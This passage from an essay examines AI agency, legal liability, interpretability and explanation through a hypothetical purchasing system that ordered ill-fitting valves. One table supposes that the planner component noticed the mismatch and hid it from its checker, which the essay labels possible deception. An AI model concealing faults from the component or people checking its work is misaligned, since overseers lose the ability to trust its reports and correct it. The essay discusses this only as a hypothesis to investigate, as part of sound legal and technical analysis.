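*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this better by allowing several steps to contribute to a failure. Its method uses a model to generate a reason for each step and a suggestion for what the component should have done. But some faults are missing instructions, which don't appear in the log. For example, nobody had told the checker to compare orders with the pump designs. Finding the decisive step also doesn't show that the component responsible was an agent. If the payment program had sent the money twice, the error would have been in a component with no AI.

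### Investigating the valve order

The logs would show every step from the notice about the factory to the deposit, including that the planner read the entry about a shortage before it added the valves. They wouldn't prove that the entry caused the planner to add the valves, but the engineers could test this without looking inside a model, by deleting the entry and rerunning the planner several times.

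Internal evidence would be more useful for finding out why the planner ordered parts that didn't fit, because the same logs are compatible with at least three explanations.

| Explanation | What researchers might find inside the planner | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| It never considered whether the valves fitted | No trace of the pump designs while it wrote the order | Ignorance |
| It registered the mismatch but gave it too little weight | A state for "does not fit" that changes the order only when researchers strengthen it | Poor judgement |
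| It registered the mismatch and hid it from the checker | The same state, which also changes what the planner writes to the checker | Possibly deception |

The explanation does not affect the supplier, whose contract is valid either way. It matters to the engineers, because they could give the pump designs to a planner that lacked them but should be reluctant to keep one that deceives the checker. It would also matter to anyone who wanted to blame the system.

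Even perfect interpretability tools would leave some questions unanswered. A finding about the planner's expectations wouldn't show whether the whole system wanted a reserve of valves. That depends on whether the other components would have worked around obstacles to get one, which is easier to test by creating obstacles than by examining the components' internals. The finding also wouldn't show whether the planner was conscious of anything, or which person should have arranged for someone to review an order of this size.

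### Knowledge and intent without inner evidence

A court can also decide what a system knew without looking inside it, if the law supplies a presumption. Section 81-103 of the draft bill from the Delaware General Assembly, which would let an AI agent manage a company, presumes that the agent and its company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" it has. It also presumes that the agent intended its own acts, any act it directed another person to take, and any consequences "reasonably foreseeable to an ordinarily prudent individual".

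This would help the foundry if the whole purchasing system were the manager of such a company. The negotiator's email to the foundry is in the system's records, so the law would presume that the system knew about the encouragement when the planner cancelled, and the foundry wouldn't have to prove that the information reached the planner. If the company had named only the planner as manager, the foundry would have to argue that the planner could have found the email. The owner's description of its own system could therefore affect the outcome.

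The words "can derive" are very broad, because a modern language model can work out an enormous number of things if asked. Read literally, the rule presumes that the purchasing system knows the import regulations of every country its training covered, and everything that follows from combining them with the supplier's catalogue. No human buyer knows nearly as much. The company might therefore find it hard to claim ignorance about anything.

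It is also unclear whether the company could rebut the presumption. A presumption normally holds until someone produces enough evidence against it. But another part of the section provides that a person knows a fact if "deemed" to know it under the same rule, and lawyers usually use that word for something nobody may dispute. If rebuttal is possible, companies would have a reason to pay for interpretability research, since evidence from inside the planner might show that it never connected the two facts. If rebuttal isn't possible, such evidence would not affect what the law treats as known.

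The presumption of intent is stranger, because American courts usually treat people as intending a harm only if they wanted it or were almost certain it would happen. They treat harm that was merely foreseeable as carelessness. When the purchasing system tells a haulier to overload a lorry, a prudent person would foresee that somebody might get hurt, so the draft would presume that the system intended the cyclist's injuries. Liability insurance often excludes harm that the insured party intended. Unless the policy or the courts dealt with this, the presumption could prevent the cyclist from collecting the insurance money.

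The standard also depends on what a human would foresee. A system that runs thousands of forecasts might predict that cancelling one small order will bankrupt a fragile supplier, although no ordinary buyer would guess it. The presumption wouldn't treat the bankruptcy as intended, so the supplier's lawyers would want the logs and, if possible, evidence from inside the model.

None of this makes the system an agent in List's sense. Delaware would be giving courts a rule for cases where they can't establish what happened inside a machine, and it could apply the same rule to a machine that had no internal state functioning as a belief.

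### Decisions that people can read

Hoel and Aguirre would deal with the same uncertainty by requiring companies to use registered AI systems whose decisions are human-readable in court, so that nobody can use AI to avoid liability. Delaware's draft instead lets a court draw conclusions about a system it can't understand.

How demanding a readability requirement would be depends on what counts as readable. Most businesses could already keep a complete log of messages and actions. They could also ask the planner to explain its orders, though the explanation might leave out reasons it never wrote down. An account of what in the model produced an order would be far more valuable, but current tools can provide only parts of it. If the law demanded a full account now, it would rule out almost every large language model. Accepting the model's own explanation would make compliance easy, but the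 court might learn very little.

*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that explanations produced after a decision do more to defend institutions than to help anyone understand the decision. It recommends models that people can read from the start for high-stakes decisions based on structured data. These would suit part of the purchasing system. Checking a price against a limit, for example, needs only a simple rule that a judge can easily read. Working out what a factory's closing notice means for the supply of valves is much harder to reduce to simple rules.

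Esposito, in *Transparency versus explanation*, thinks that people who ask for an explanation often don't want an account of a system's inner workings. Humans explain themselves without revealing their nerve connections, and a machine can similarly restate its decision in terms that make sense to the listener. That may well be enough for a foundry owner who asks why an order was cancelled and what to offer next time. It isn't enough once the owner suspects the explanation is false. A human witness can be cross-examined and punished for lying, and a court needs some substitute for those checks when the explanation comes from the planner.

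European law already gives people some rights to an explanation, which Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* finds in both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An applicant rejected by the pump company's hiring system might be able to use this right, but the foundry couldn't, because the GDPR protects individuals and not companies.

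### Whether opacity makes a system more of an agent

Some writers treat the difficulty of understanding a system as a reason to regard it as an agent. Dennett thinks the intentional stance is most useful when a design is too complicated to follow. Gervais and Nay include opacity among their factors for treating AI conduct as intentional. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose "Operational Agency", a legal fiction for systems that act with great independence but don't fit rules about human states of mind. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), they argue similarly for "functional equivalence" in copyright, patent and tort law, while accepting that AI systems lack human-like consciousness or culpability.

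Opacity is very weak evidence of agency. The weather is hard to predict, but no one considers it an agent. If the pump company encrypted its logs and lost the key, the purchasing system would become harder to understand without becoming more of an agent. People who lack a better description of an opaque system may find it convenient to call it an agent, but that doesn't show that it is one.

A legal fiction can survive this objection because it doesn't have to be true, but it still has to be useful. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful just when the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. A fiction that moved responsibility to the system would also reward companies for making their software harder to understand, because doing so could reduce their liability. Gervais and Nay avoid this problem because they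 always ultimately attribute the system's intentional conduct to a principal.

The opposite argument treats opacity as a choice developers make. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers a developer who claims an injury was unforeseeable because the chain of events was new or obscure. Abungu replies that developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability and predictability. If those choices make surprising results more likely, the developer shouldn't be excused because a result was surprising.

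Abungu would mainly change how American courts decide whether a defendant in a negligence case had a duty of care. Courts would use clear categories that favour injured people, instead of asking whether this defendant could have foreseen this kind of accident. They would still look closely at the facts when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm. The proposal covers personal injury, so it could help the cyclist but not the foundry or the valve supplier.

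The argument is least convincing when applied to the internals of large models. Nobody knows how to build a fully readable language model with the abilities of today's best ones, so the planner's developer had no equally good transparent version to choose. But the developer chose to sell the model, and the pump company chose to let it instruct hauliers. Both could have used something simpler for decisions that might injure people.

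The argument is much stronger when applied to how components fit together. Keeping logs, recording assurances, and storing old versions of a model so that investigators can test them are ordinary engineering decisions. A company that skips them makes its own system harder to understand, usually to save money. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar point about supervision. It quotes OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT users are "always in control" and replies that users can oversee an AI agent only if its builders deliberately create workable ways to do so. In a system like the pump company's, the contractor who connected the components, or the company itself, makes many of these choices. Holding only the models' developers liable for opacity would therefore miss some of the people best placed to reduce it.

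### Whether a full explanation would remove agency

Even if researchers could eventually explain every step between the factory's notice and the valve order as arithmetic, that wouldn't show that the planner never believed anything. Similarly, if neuroscientists could explain a human buyer's order one nerve cell at a time, we would have learned how she came to expect a shortage, and it would be odd to conclude that she hadn't expected one.

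Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses the view that black-box AI shouldn't make legal decisions because its explanations aren't anchored in motivations. Opponents reply that human brains are just as inaccessible (the "universal inscrutability argument"). Nobody knows in mechanical detail how a judge's brain reaches a verdict, yet judges give reasons and other people assess them. If people can have reasons when nobody knows how their brains work in such detail, it is hard to see why finding out would mean they had none.

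A complete mechanical account is a bigger problem for List than for Dennett, because List's case for group agency depends on behaviour that we can't explain without beliefs and goals, and such an account seems to explain it without them. His best reply is again that "it buys ahead when it expects shortages" could stay true after the planner is replaced, whereas a mechanical explanation of one model would cover only that model.

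Some explanations show that a system lacks an ability people thought it had. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading small unconscious movements of the people watching him, and stopped tapping when they relaxed. This corrected the belief that Hans could add, but he was still an animal that wanted his reward and had found a way to get it.

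Interpretability could likewise show that the planner did not expect a shortage, however sensible its order looked to the supplier. Researchers might discover that the entry about a shortage affected the order only because it contained the word "valve" several times, and that the planner tends to buy whatever part its memory mentions most. In that case, the planner would have ordered just as many valves if the entry had used the word as often but said the shortage was over.
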